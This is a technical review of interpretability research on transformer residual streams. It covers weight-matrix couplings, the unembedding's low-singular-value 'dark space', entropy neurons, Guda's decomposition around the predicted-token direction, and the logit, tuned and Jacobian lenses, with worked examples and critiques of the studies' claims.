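Here p_i is the share of the reader's summed squared singular values that belongs to its i-th input direction, q_j is the corresponding share for the writer's j-th output direction, and θ_ij is the angle between these two directions. If either matrix is randomly oriented, C² averages exactly 1/d, whatever the singular values.

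Wang computed this for every possible pair of writer and reader in seven models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-6.9B. Between 70% and 89% of the pairs of attention heads were at least two standard deviations from chance, some strongly coupled and others closer to perpendicular than random matrices would be. Because C² averages over many pairs of directions, its standard deviation is small, so even a weak coupling can meet this threshold.

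Wang's interventions are more convincing. Wang sorted the heads into groups by their couplings alone. One group contained all five known induction heads, which continue a repeated passage by finding its earlier occurrence. Ablating that group removed 94.7% of the model's copying from context. Wang also found a two-dimensional subspace by pooling the couplings of all heads, and deleting it removed 82–96% of this copying in six models. PCA on activations picks out different directions, so it would have missed this subspace.

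Comparing readers with each other has produced less. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found that heads within one layer tend to read from distinct subspaces and write to slightly less distinct ones, but it describes these effects as very weak.

### Preparing the unembedding

The unembedding is the reader whose effect is easiest to interpret, since only softmax comes after it. It is tempting to run an SVD on W_U as it is stored, but the result can mislead. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* prepares the matrix first:

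1. Fold in the gain. Multiply column j of W_U by γ_j, the learned number by which the final normalisation multiplies coordinate j, so that the matrix includes the gain.
2. Centre over the vocabulary. Subtract from each column its mean over all tokens. This removes whatever raises every logit equally, which softmax ignores.
3. In models with LayerNorm, also remove the direction (1, 1, …, 1), which the subtraction of the mean cancels.

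Apart from the third step, the matrix to decompose is

W = (I − 11ᵀ/V) W_U diag(γ)

where V is the number of tokens and 1 is a column of V ones.

The earlier example with the rows u_yes = (1, 0, 1) and u_no = (0, 1, 1) shows why centring matters. The largest singular value of the uncentred matrix is √3, with direction (1, 1, 2)/√6. Moving along this direction raises both logits by the same amount, so it has no effect on the probabilities. After centring, this direction has singular value zero, and the only direction with a nonzero singular value is (1, −1, 0)/√2, which raises the *yes* logit and lowers the *no* logit.

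Leaving out the gain γ causes a different error. In the Qwen3 models, γ is close to zero on a few coordinates, so the model reads almost nothing from them, even if their entries in W_U are large.

The columns of V for the prepared matrix are ordered from the directions that change the logits most to those that change them least. The dark space is the span of the last 5% of these columns, or 205 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) introduced the name by analogy with dark matter, which interacts with light only indirectly.

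For most models, "dim" would be more accurate than "dark". In ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, the average squared singular value in this band was 31–41% of the average over all directions. There is also no gap in the singular values at the edge of the band, so the 5% cutoff is a convention. In GPT-2 Small, however, the singular values drop almost to zero for roughly the last dozen of 768 directions. "Dark space" also doesn't mean exactly the same subspace in every paper, because researchers prepare the matrix differently. Cancedda, for example, folded in the gain but did not centre the matrix.

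### What the 2024 studies found there

Cancedda expected the dark space to carry long-range information about the text without interfering with the next-token prediction. In the LLaMA-2 models, some attention heads and feed-forward networks write mostly to dark directions, and removing the dark component of the residual stream after an early layer raised the loss more than removing random directions did.

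The first token was the cause. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the feed-forward network of layer 3 adds a very large, almost entirely dark vector at the first position. This vector attracts the heads' spare attention, which makes the first token an attention sink. The last few layers remove the vector.

Cancedda checked this by swapping components between different texts at the same position. This leaves the first token unchanged, because it is the same in every text and can't attend to later tokens. With the first token intact, disturbing the dark component no longer caused a jump in the loss, but filtering only the first token did. Cancedda concluded that the main function of the dark space is to support attention sinks. As long as the filter spared the dark space, removing a quarter of all directions after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

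Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that some neurons in the last feed-forward network of GPT-2 Small have large output weights but hardly affect the logits directly. This is odd, because weight decay should shrink weights that have no effect. These neurons, called entropy neurons, write almost exclusively to directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero.

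To see how entropy neurons work, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average value and measured the change in loss with and without freezing the scale of the final LayerNorm. Freezing the scale removed much of the effect for entropy neurons but made little difference for randomly chosen ones. So entropy neurons work largely by making the residual stream vector longer, which lowers the model's confidence through the normalisation without changing its first choice, as adding v did in the three-dimensional example.

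One such neuron makes the model's predictions less confident when text repeats. Capping its activation at its average during a repeated passage lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%.

Later work supports the view that these neurons affect entropy through the normalisation scale. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) ablated the three strongest of them in GPT-2 Medium, with and without LayerNorm. The ablation had a large effect on entropy in the original model and essentially none in the version without LayerNorm.

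Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found the same subspace using activations. Most sparse autoencoder features are rarely active, but some, called dense features, are active on more than a tenth of tokens. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, about 40% of dense features point noticeably towards the last ten singular directions of the unembedding, compared with 0.4% of all features. Ablating some of these dense features changed the entropy far more than ablating random features, and freezing the normalisation scale weakened the effect of the feature with the largest effect. Ablating others had almost no effect on entropy, so this subspace must do more than regulate confidence.

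It is also unclear how much of a model's confidence these neurons explain. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, although post-training changes confidence considerably. That search considered only neurons with large output weights. According to *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have smaller output weights than other neurons, so such a search could miss some of them.

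### What the 2026 studies added

According to the 2024 account, the model uses the dark space for an attention sink and for scaling all the logits up or down together. If so, the dark space's direct effect on the choice of the next token should be small.

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* tested this in the ten models mentioned above. For each of 1,024 documents, it replaced the dark component of the final vector with its average over other documents, while holding the normalisation scale fixed. It compared the effect with that of changes of exactly the same length in random subspaces.

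As expected, the dark changes moved the logits less than the random ones, but they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. They changed which token was most probable in 25–48% of documents, compared with 10–29% for the random changes.

The explanation is that a singular value counts every token equally. Suppose a model is torn between *cup* and *glass*. If a change raises one of these logits by ε and lowers the other by ε, the squared distance that the logits move is 2ε². The same shift between two absurd candidates covers the same distance, but only the first affects the prediction. For small changes, the effect on the probabilities (measured by KL divergence) is about

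F = ½ Σ p_t (δ_t − δ̄)²

where δ_t is the change in the logit of token t, p_t is its probability and δ̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. With *cup* and *glass* at one half each, F is ε²/2. For the absurd pair it is practically zero.

A direction can therefore have a small singular value because the vocabulary as a whole barely varies along it, even though the few plausible tokens differ along it. In the models, the share of the difference between the unembedding rows of the two leading candidates that lay in the dark space was several times the share for a random direction. Most of this excess is common to all frequent tokens, and a smaller part is specific to the candidates in a given context. Artificially flattening the predictions, so that many tokens were about equally likely, removed the excess effect.

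"Disproportionately" refers to the effect per unit of change in the logits. In nine of the ten models, removing the 5% of directions with the largest singular values caused at least as large a total increase in loss as removing the dark space. The effect of the dark space also varies across documents. In the median document, a change in the dark space raised the loss about as much as a random change, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss.

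Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, looked at earlier layers and left the first token untouched, so attention sinks at that position can't explain their results. They gave models 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 again, so that a model could predict the repeated tokens only by copying. They swapped dark components between sequences over four consecutive layers, which cut copying accuracy by up to 95% in Qwen3-8B. Copying remained mostly intact when, as a control, they swapped components from the middle of the unembedding's spectrum, using enough directions to do equal damage on ordinary text.

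They next used passages with a false fact inserted, so the model had to contradict what it learned in training to follow the passage. This time they shuffled dark components among the positions of each text in layers 20–23. The table shows how often the model preferred the passage's answer or, for questions about cities asked without a passage, the true answer.

| Model and task | Unaltered | Middle of spectrum shuffled | Dark space shuffled |
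|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, altered passages (NQ-Swap) | 88% | 81% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B, facts about cities | 100% | 83% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, altered passages (NQ-Swap) | 83% | 87% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, facts about cities | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Shuffling the dark space weakened the use of the passage and left stored facts almost intact. The effect was large in Qwen and moderate in Llama, whose score on a second set of conflicting passages fell only from 96% to 92%. The remembered answer and an unrelated wrong answer gained about equally, so shuffling didn't shift the model's answers specifically toward what it remembered.

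If dark components help a model use its context, their size might show how much it is doing so. Kuleshova and colleagues therefore computed the share of a vector's length that lies in the dark space:

‖P_dark h‖ / ‖h‖

where P_dark is the projection onto that space. They used a low value as a warning that an answer isn't supported by the supplied documents. On a question-answering benchmark, the AUROC was 0.72–0.77 for three models. In Llama-2-7B, the figure was 0.72 with the dark space but 0.50 and 0.52 with middle and random subspaces of the same size, which is guessing. A combined detector that also scored the use of stored knowledge did less well on news summaries, at 0.58–0.66.

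The dark space can be computed without a judge, but the tuned detector depends on one because its layer and number of dimensions were chosen partly using labelled answers. For people without labels, Kuleshova and colleagues suggest defaulting to a layer about 80% of the way through the model and a number of dimensions equal to 1.5–3% of the model's width.

### How both sets of findings can hold

Part of the answer lies in the final normalisation. Split the last vector into h = v + n, where n is the part in the dark space. With the gain folded into W, and leaving aside any shift common to all tokens, RMSNorm and the unembedding compute

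logits = (Wv + Wn) / s, where s² = (‖v‖² + ‖n‖²) / d

So n can affect the prediction through s, as with the entropy neurons, and through Wn, which is small but not zero.

Suppose the scale s is 1, the logits of *cup* and *glass* are 5 and 4.9, and a hundred other tokens have logits of 0. The probabilities are 39% for *cup*, 35% for *glass* and 26% for the others combined. Suppose an entropy neuron then adds a vector perpendicular to h and three quarters as long, in directions where W is practically zero. This raises s to 1.25 and lowers the two logits to 4 and 3.92. *Cup* is still the most likely token, but its probability drops to 27%, and the hundred other tokens now have a combined probability of almost half.

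Starting again from the original values, we hold s fixed and change n so that the logit for *cup* falls by 0.15 and the logit for *glass* rises by 0.15. These small changes to only two logits are enough to put *glass* ahead, by 41% to 33%.

Stolfo and colleagues studied the first route, and the 2026 experiment on the smallest singular directions isolated the second by freezing s. Neither study rules out the other route. The scale accounts for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 7B, and about 40% in Pythia, so these neurons may also have a direct effect. When the experimenters replaced the whole dark component and let the model recompute s, the effect relative to random changes was 1.00–1.21 times what it had been with s frozen. The direct route therefore accounts for most of the effect of that larger intervention.

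The two experiments also cover slightly different directions. In GPT-2 Small, the entropy neurons use the dozen or so directions that the unembedding barely reads. A 5% band would have 38 dimensions in that model, and the unembedding reads most of them weakly, but more strongly than it reads those dozen.

The final normalisation can't explain attention sinks or the use of context, because both arise in earlier layers, and later blocks can still act on dark components there. For example, a dark component at layer 20 can influence where a head attends, and the head can then write its result to directions that the unembedding reads well. Kuleshova and colleagues suspect a route like this but haven't traced it. Such a route would fit their finding that the dark share becomes less informative near the final layer, where the model is preparing its prediction.

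Cancedda also swapped dark components while keeping the first token intact, but saw no jump in the loss. His result may differ from that of Kuleshova and colleagues because he measured the average loss on ordinary text. Their swaps also did little harm on ordinary text in most layers, and the damage appeared only when they tested copying separately. Most tokens in ordinary text don't depend on copying a particular earlier token, so the average can hide a failure to copy. The models also differ, and the weaker effect in Llama-3.1 suggests that LLaMA-2 may rely on the dark space less than Qwen3 does.

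The dark space probably has several uses. Cancedda found that other tokens that attract a lot of attention also have large dark components, but in directions nearly perpendicular to the first token's. Kuleshova and colleagues note that the entropy neurons in *Context Copying Modulation* suppress copying from the context, while the dark components they studied in earlier layers support it. The dark space of an 8-billion-parameter model has 205 dimensions, which is enough for both effects.

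## The direction of the predicted token and the space orthogonal to it

The dark space depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. In August 2026, Guda developed an approach that uses the unembedding row of the token the model is about to predict as a reference direction. The approach describes the rest of the residual stream relative to this direction, which changes whenever the predicted token does.

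### Four components

For each prompt, Guda records the vector h at the last position in every layer. As before, û is the unit-length row of the token the model finally predicts. The decomposition has four steps:

1. Project h onto û. This gives the component P, h_P = û(ûᵀh), and leaves the remainder r = h − h_P.
2. Collect the remainders of all prompts, subtract their mean and run PCA. The k_D leading directions form the columns of B_D, and the component D is h_D = B_D B_Dᵀ r.
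3. Do the same with what is left, r′ = r − h_D. The k_S leading directions give the component S, h_S = B_S B_Sᵀ r′.
4. Call the rest the complement, or F: h_F = r′ − h_S.

The rank k_D is the participation ratio of the centred remainders, rounded to a whole number and limited to the range 2 to 12. The rank k_S is set the same way, with limits of 4 and 16. F has about 99% or more of the dimensions.

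In the earlier example with h = (2, 1, 1), the predicted token is *yes*, whose row is (1, 0, 1). P is then (1.5, 0, 1.5) and the remainder is (0.5, 1, −0.5). The remainder adds nothing to the *yes* logit but adds 0.5 to the *no* logit. If we make it four times as long, *no* rises from 2 to 3.5 while *yes* stays at 3. Leaving normalisation aside, the prediction flips even though P hasn't changed. Because the complement leaves out only the direction of the predicted token's row, the rows of other tokens can lie largely inside it, so it is not a dark space.

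Guda describes P, D, S and F as running from near the prediction to far from it. Guda explains in a later post that "proximity" means how early the procedure extracts a component, and after P the components come out in order of variance. The term doesn't refer to angle, since D, S and F are all meant to be perpendicular to û. They are only approximately perpendicular when prompts have different predicted tokens, because the PCA in step 2 pools remainders that are perpendicular to different rows.

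### Why the leading components are narrow

Guda applied the decomposition to eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, ten instruction-tuned and eight base. They come from six families: Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Mixtral, Qwen and GPT-OSS. There were three sets of prompts:

- The constrained set has 14 questions with one-token answers, each in 16 wordings, for a total of 224 prompts.
- The open-ended set has 96 story openings in 12 categories.
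- The diverse set has 84 prompts in 21 groups of four, including code, mathematics and several languages.

On the constrained set, the effective dimension in the instruction-tuned models averaged 4.0 for D and 10.5 for S. D, S and P together had fewer than 20 dimensions in each of these models, whose widths range from 2,880 to 8,192. Neither effective dimension correlated significantly with width (r = 0.27 and −0.28), though ten models are too few to rule out a moderate trend. In the base models, D had between 2.9 and 7.2 dimensions.

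Guda concludes that the part of the stream aligned with the prediction has a fixed size and that extra width adds dimensions only to the orthogonal complement. This is true of the number of dimensions, but the complement's *effective* dimension doesn't grow with width. It ranged from 33 to 65, with the two widest models at 36 and 43 and the two narrowest at 48 and 65.

The increase from D to S to F is largely a result of the procedure. Suppose 100 directions have variances of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on down to 1/10,000. The rule gives D two dimensions and S seven, and leaves a complement with an effective dimension of about 23. The increase occurs here without a language model because removing the largest variances from a list like this one leaves a flatter list, which has a higher participation ratio.

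The absolute numbers depend on the prompts. On the open-ended set, the effective dimension of D averaged 13.6 and reached 23.4 in one model. In follow-up experiments, Guda found that clutter, paraphrase and changes of format barely affected the spectrum, but including more genuinely different items while holding the number of prompts fixed widened it substantially. The constrained set has only 14 questions, so the averages for the questions can't span more than 13 dimensions in any model. The figure of under 20 therefore reflects how many distinctions the prompts required, and Guda now accepts that it isn't evidence of what happens within a single run. The comparison between models is still informative, because models of very different widths use about the same number of dimensions for the same prompts.

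On the constrained set, the ranks never reached their caps. On the open-ended set, the participation ratio averaged 22 at the layer where Guda later intervened, so k_D and k_S reached their caps of 12 and 16 in all ten models. The average of 13.6 comes from the uncapped spectrum, so the caps don't explain it. But the interventions used the capped subspaces, so in a typical model about ten directions that the participation ratio would have assigned to D went to S or beyond it.

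### The angle between the prediction and the main axes of variance

The angle between the predicted token's direction and the principal variance axes, averaged over layers, was 84° on the constrained set, 87° on the open-ended set and 86° on the diverse set. Guda takes this as a sign that models keep most of their variation nearly orthogonal to the readout, so that it doesn't disturb the choice of token.

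The angles alone don't support this. In a 4,096-dimensional stream, a random direction makes an angle of about 89° with any single axis and about 87° with a 12-dimensional subspace. The measured angles are therefore about what chance would give, or slightly smaller. At the final layer they fall to 73°, 82° and 81°, which is well below chance for a few axes. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* warns that angles near 90° are easy to overinterpret in high dimensions and compares its measurements with matched random controls.

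One of those controls gives better evidence for Guda's idea. In five small networks, the researcher turned the value vectors, which attention copies between positions, by 10° towards the readout. This raised the loss 64 times as much as turning them the same amount in a random direction. When each position kept its own turned vector, with no mixing across positions, the ratio fell to 1.05. So keeping the copied vectors away from the readout protects the prediction, at least in networks of this size.

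### Why similar prompts are further apart in the complement

Guda also tested whether each component separates the groups of prompts, by comparing the cosine similarity of prompts from the same group with that of prompts from different groups. The gap is expressed in standard deviations (Cohen's d). Prompts from the same group were clearly more alike in D, and the gap was smaller in S. In the complement, the gap was negative in 27 of 30 combinations of model and prompt set, meaning that prompts from the same group were less alike than prompts from different groups. After Guda removed the complement's leading directions, the gap was negative in all 30.

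Guda suggests that variants of a question reach the same answer through slightly different states in D and S, and that the complement compensates for the differences. The later post is more cautious and says that the experiments do not explain the result.

Guda also says that the construction doesn't force the negative sign, but a simple calculation suggests that it may. Suppose D and S contain all the differences between group averages. In the complement, every group then has the same average, and the deviations from it within a group of n prompts must add up to zero. With two prompts, one deviation is exactly the opposite of the other. In general, the average dot product of two deviations from the same group is

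−(mean squared length) / (n − 1)

while for two deviations from different groups it is zero. The same-group pairs come out less alike even if the complement holds nothing but noise.

The numbers fit this explanation. On the constrained set, D and S have about 14 dimensions, enough to contain all the differences between 14 group averages. The groups have 16, 8 and 4 members in the three sets, so the forced effect should be weakest on the constrained set and strongest on the diverse one. For the leading part of the complement, Guda reports gaps with average magnitudes of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.44, in the same order, and attributes the increase to the diversity of the prompts. The three exceptions to the negative sign are all on the constrained set, where the groups are largest. Fitting D and S on some prompts and measuring the gap on others would show whether this explanation is correct, because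 the deviations of new prompts don't have to add up to zero.

### Which components change the next token

In a first set of interventions, Guda altered one component once, at an early layer. Randomly rotating D within its own subspace changed the next-token probabilities only slightly, with a KL divergence of 0.05. The rotation turned D by about 102° on average, but later blocks mostly reversed it. By the second-to-last layer, D was within two degrees of its normal direction in all seven models without expert routing.

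Guda therefore repeated the rotation at every generated token, about 70% of the way through the network, on 80 of the open-ended prompts. The table gives averages for the ten instruction-tuned models. The third column shows how many tokens matched the normal output before the first difference. The fourth shows the share of outputs that were a different kind of response, such as writing advice instead of the next lines of a story.

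| Rotated subspace | Dimensions | Matching tokens | Different kind of response | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 12 | 1.2 | 42.3% | 6.1% |
| S | 16 | 5.6 | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| Leading part of the complement | 33–51 | 6.5 | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| Random | 12 | 22.9 | 1.5% | 2.1% |

For example, when the prompt described a spacecraft emerging from hyperspace, Llama 8B normally continued the story. With D rotated, it began by offering to continue and asking about the context. With S rotated, it produced the same first 31 tokens as it did without the rotation, and then slightly different details.

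Rotating D changed the first token in 64% of cases, compared with 28% for S and 23% for the leading part of the complement. This shows that a model's choice of next token depends on much more than the component along û. In GPT-OSS 120B, however, rotating S changed the first token more often than rotating D did.

Guda also claims that D controls the opening of the text while S affects its later course. The timing doesn't require this, since a disturbance that is weaker at every token would produce the same delay. If a rotation has a fixed chance p of changing each token, the average number of matching tokens before the first change is (1 − p)/p. That gives 0.6 for D, 2.5 for S and 3.3 for the leading part of the complement. All three measured figures are about twice as large, probably because some prompts are easier to disturb than others.

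Rotating S may well disturb the model less because S holds less variance per direction, so the rotation moves the stream less. Rotating the random subspace probably moves it even less. A fair comparison would move the stream by the same distance in each case. The difference in the kind of change is harder to explain by the size of the disturbance. Even if every change of response type came from an output that differed at its first token, such outputs would be about twice as likely to change type under D as under S.

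S and the leading part of the complement behaved in statistically indistinguishable ways, so Guda treats the components as cuts through a continuum. The cut between D and S fell at 12 dimensions in every model because of the preset maximum. Nobody has tested whether the change in behaviour would shift if the cut were moved.

### Scrambling and shrinking the complement

To test whether the complement's direction or its size matters more, Guda shuffled its coordinates and randomly flipped their signs, which keeps its length but destroys its direction. In a separate test, he halved its length and kept its direction. Each change was made once, at an early layer. Shuffling gave a KL divergence of 2.85, about sixty times the 0.047 from halving. On the diverse prompts, 6% of outputs were unchanged after shuffling, compared with 39% after halving. Most of the altered outputs were still coherent.

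The two changes are not the same size, though. Shuffling a long vector leaves it roughly perpendicular to its original direction, so it moves by about 1.4 times its length, while halving moves it by only 0.5 times. Normalisation adds to the imbalance. The complement includes the average activation and nearly all the dimensions, so halving it should come close to halving the whole vector, which the next block's normalisation largely reverses. Guda cites Vardhan and Sai Teja (2026), who matched the size of the two kinds of change in Pythia models and still found that changes of angle did more damage. The general conclusion is probably right, but the factor of sixty overstates it.

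A different experiment found directions in the complement that generation depends on. Guda ran PCA on the changes in the complement from one generated token to the next, then rotated the leading directions (64 in nine models and 10 in Mistral 7B). The output was incoherent in 92% of cases, compared with 9% after rotating the leading directions found by comparing prompts. The original decomposition could easily miss these directions because its PCA uses only the last token of each prompt and therefore doesn't capture change during generation.

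### One anchor for every layer

Guda uses the final predicted token as the anchor even at layers where it is not yet the model's top prediction. In the twelve-layer networks of *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, the final token became the top prediction and stayed there from around layer 9 on average, but at 39% of positions this didn't happen until the last layer. The angles averaged over depth therefore include many layers at which û belongs to a token that isn't yet the top prediction.

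Guda replies that the anchor is fixed deliberately, because if each layer had its own, a change between layers could come from the anchor rather than from the stream. That is a good reason to use a fixed anchor when comparing layers, but it doesn't make û a meaningful direction at layer 5.

A bigger concern is that the anchor may not matter. Removing a direction that is 84° from a principal axis takes away about 1% of that axis, so D should be close to what ordinary PCA finds, except near the final layer. Subtracting a different û from each prompt can also create new differences between prompts with different predicted tokens.

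The best evidence that the anchor adds something comes from a measure of how tightly the prompts cluster. The measure divides the distance to a prompt's eighth-nearest neighbour by the average distance between all prompts. It was lowest in D and highest in F, which is partly expected because distances even out as the number of dimensions grows. Ordinary PCA with matched ranks gave the same order, but the difference between D and F was only 80% as large on the constrained set, 71% on the open-ended set and 46% on the diverse set. Guda measured this at the final layer, where û is closest to the main axes, and acknowledges that the PCA control also builds its components differently, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the anchor.

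### Two meanings of "privileged"

Guda calls the predicted token's direction privileged. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) had already used the word differently, for individual coordinates, in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. In theory, coordinates should be no more likely to carry information than random directions, because rotating the stream and adjusting the matrices to match doesn't change what the model computes. In trained models, however, some coordinates do stand out, and a set of such axes is called a privileged basis.

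Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes of the privileged basis. They provisionally blamed Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales updates separately for each dimension. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* then replaced Adam with plain gradient descent (SGD), and the resulting models had no privileged basis.

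The two meanings differ under rotation. If we rotate the stream and all the matrices, the special coordinates become mixtures of coordinates. The predicted token's row and the principal components rotate along with the activations, so every angle and variance in Guda's decomposition stays the same. Guda's structure could therefore exist in a model with no privileged basis.

Guda argues that "privileged" should at least mean statistically distinct from the rest of the stream, and that the ordering exceeds this minimum because it predicts how the output changes after an intervention. Showing that the predicted token makes the ordering special would require repeating the decomposition with the runner-up token's row or a random direction as the anchor, which Guda lists as an open test. If the results stayed the same, "privileged" would describe the directions of highest variance and have little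 to do with the predicted token.

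## Readouts built from the average effect on later words

Guda compares every layer with one row of the unembedding, although the model applies that row only after its last block. Earlier blocks may write the same concept along a different direction, which later blocks then convert. In interpretability research, a "lens" is a method that turns an intermediate activation into a score for every token. The main lenses differ in how they handle this conversion between directions.

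### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, assumes that there is nothing to convert. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding directly to the stream at layer ℓ:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* why the logit lens can fail. Only the last layers have to line up with W_U, so an earlier layer can use whatever direction suits the next computation. They cite measurements by Belrose and colleagues (2023), in which the covariance of the activations differed more between layers that were further apart. Belrose and colleagues also found that the logit lens favours certain tokens, is unreliable in early layers, and doesn't work at all on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

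Their alternative, the tuned lens, fits a matrix A_ℓ and a constant vector b_ℓ for each layer:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Training adjusts both, without labels, so that the readout matches the model's own final prediction as closely as possible. But a lens fitted this way scores better on this objective if it predicts the final answer from early signs of it, even at layers where the model is still computing an intermediate step.

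*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, shows both failures, numbering a model's layers from 0 to 100. To answer one prompt with *red*, the model first has to work out that the question is about Mars. The tuned lens ranks *red* first from layer 38 onwards and never ranks *Mars* first. The logit lens shows *Mars* and then *red* in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it returns fragments such as *vah*. In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and its predictions were better than the logit lens's because of b_ℓ, which is the same for every input.

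### Deriving the Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which uses the model's own derivatives. Suppose we add a small vector δ to the stream at layer ℓ and position t. The later blocks process the altered stream, and attention carries the change to later positions. To first order, the final stream at position t′ changes by

(∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t)) δ

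The derivative here is a Jacobian, a d × d matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the final vector changes with coordinate j of the earlier one. Because the model is nonlinear, this matrix differs from prompt to prompt and from position to position. Gurnee and colleagues average it over source positions t, over target positions t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens:

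J_ℓ = E[∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t)]

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

These readouts average the Jacobian over prompts because the Jacobian of a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with its particular use of that concept in that prompt.

In practice, the calculation goes like this:

1. Run the model on a passage and store the stream at every layer and position.
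2. Take one coordinate of the final stream, add it up over all positions, and backpropagate. One backward pass gives the derivative of this sum with respect to every earlier activation.
3. Average the result over source positions. This gives one row of the passage's matrix.
4. Repeat for all d coordinates, then average the matrices of all passages.

Step 2 sums over later positions instead of averaging over them as the formula does. If all passages have the same length, the sum differs from an equal-weight average over all pairs of positions only by a constant factor, which the final normalisation removes. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the published code also skips the first 16 positions of each passage because they act as attention sinks. Gurnee and colleagues stop at the second-to-last layer for Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main model, because including the last block sometimes made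 the readouts noisier.

The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix I. Since blocks add to the stream, the final vector at a position is h_ℓ plus all later updates, and the summed Jacobian has the form

I + (derivatives of the later updates at this and all later positions)

The logit lens keeps only the identity term, I. Near the output, few updates to the residual stream remain, so the two lenses give nearly the same result.

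Fitting the J-lens requires ordinary text but no verdicts from a judge, so it passes the deletion test for a judge. Checking that it works, however, requires known answers. Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts, each with an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens ranked this concept higher than the logit lens and the tuned lens did on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. On questions with several steps, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but it isn't fitted to that task. Fitting it on as few as ten passages was enough to beat both other lenses.

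A newer version, the J++ lens, lacks some of this independence. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives. The J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the averages using learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. The result is still one matrix per layer. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, the weights come from tasks whose hidden step is known, such as identifying the heart when asked how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, so the lens depends on having such tasks.

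### An average in two dimensions

Suppose the stream has two dimensions. At some early layer, the first coordinate measures how much a passage is about the sea, and the second measures whether a statement in it is true. After the final layer, the first coordinate is the logit of *sea* and the second is the logit of *yes*. Half of the prompts ask whether the statement is true, and half ask whether it is false.

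The sea coordinate has the same effect in every prompt. The truth coordinate has a stronger effect, but its sign depends on the question. The Jacobian is diag(1, 3) for the first kind of prompt and diag(1, −3) for the second, and the average is

J = diag(1, 0)

For the activation h = (1, 2), the actual Jacobians give (1, 6) and (1, −6), while the J-lens gives (1, 0). The J-lens therefore ranks *sea* first and misses the second coordinate, which decides the answer in every prompt. The logit lens, which leaves h unchanged, ranks *yes* first whichever question is in the prompt.

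The cancellation depends on the mixture of prompts. If three quarters of them ask whether the statement is true, the average becomes diag(1, 1.5), and *yes* has the highest score, 3. Gurnee and colleagues tried restricting the text and leaving out certain positions, but neither change clearly improved on their default. Still, the lens can miss an effect that is vital to the model if that effect reverses in half of the contexts.

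### J-lens vectors and the J-space

Each token has its own J-lens vector at each layer. With u_i for the token's row of the unembedding and γ for the gain of the final normalisation, it is

v_i = J_ℓᵀ diag(γ) u_i

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) gives this formula and includes the gain where the model has one. If the normalisation scale is held fixed, the dot product v_i · h is proportional to the token's logit under the lens. A small change along v_i therefore raises that logit more than any other change of the same length, on average over the current and later positions. Steering usually adds a vector at every token. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) points out that the effects then add up, so v_i remains approximately the best direction. Because the formula uses logits rather than probabilities, a J-lens vector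 can include a part that raises all logits equally, which does not change the softmax output.

In the two-dimensional example, the vector for *sea* is (1, 0). The vector for *yes* is (0, 0) under the equal mixture and (0, 1.5) under the other.

It is natural to expect these vectors to span a small subspace of "things the model could say", but a vocabulary has many more tokens than the stream has dimensions. In the models that Gurnee and colleagues examined, the J-lens vectors typically span the entire stream. Any activation is then a combination of them, in infinitely many ways. What distinguishes activations is how well a *few* of the vectors can reproduce them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of all points of the form

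Σ c_i v_i, with every c_i ≥ 0 and at most k of them above zero

They usually set k to 25 or less, because they found about that many vectors meaningfully active at once.

For fixed k, every choice of k tokens gives a cone, and the J-space is the union of these cones. Suppose there are three J-lens vectors in a plane, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). With k = 1, the J-space consists of three rays. This isn't a subspace, because it contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their sum (1, 1), and it doesn't contain (−1, 0) either. With k = 2, the three cones cover the whole plane, so the definition must specify k. The paper's formal appendix uses linear spans where it should use cones. Spans would allow negative coefficients, which the paper's text and method both rule out.

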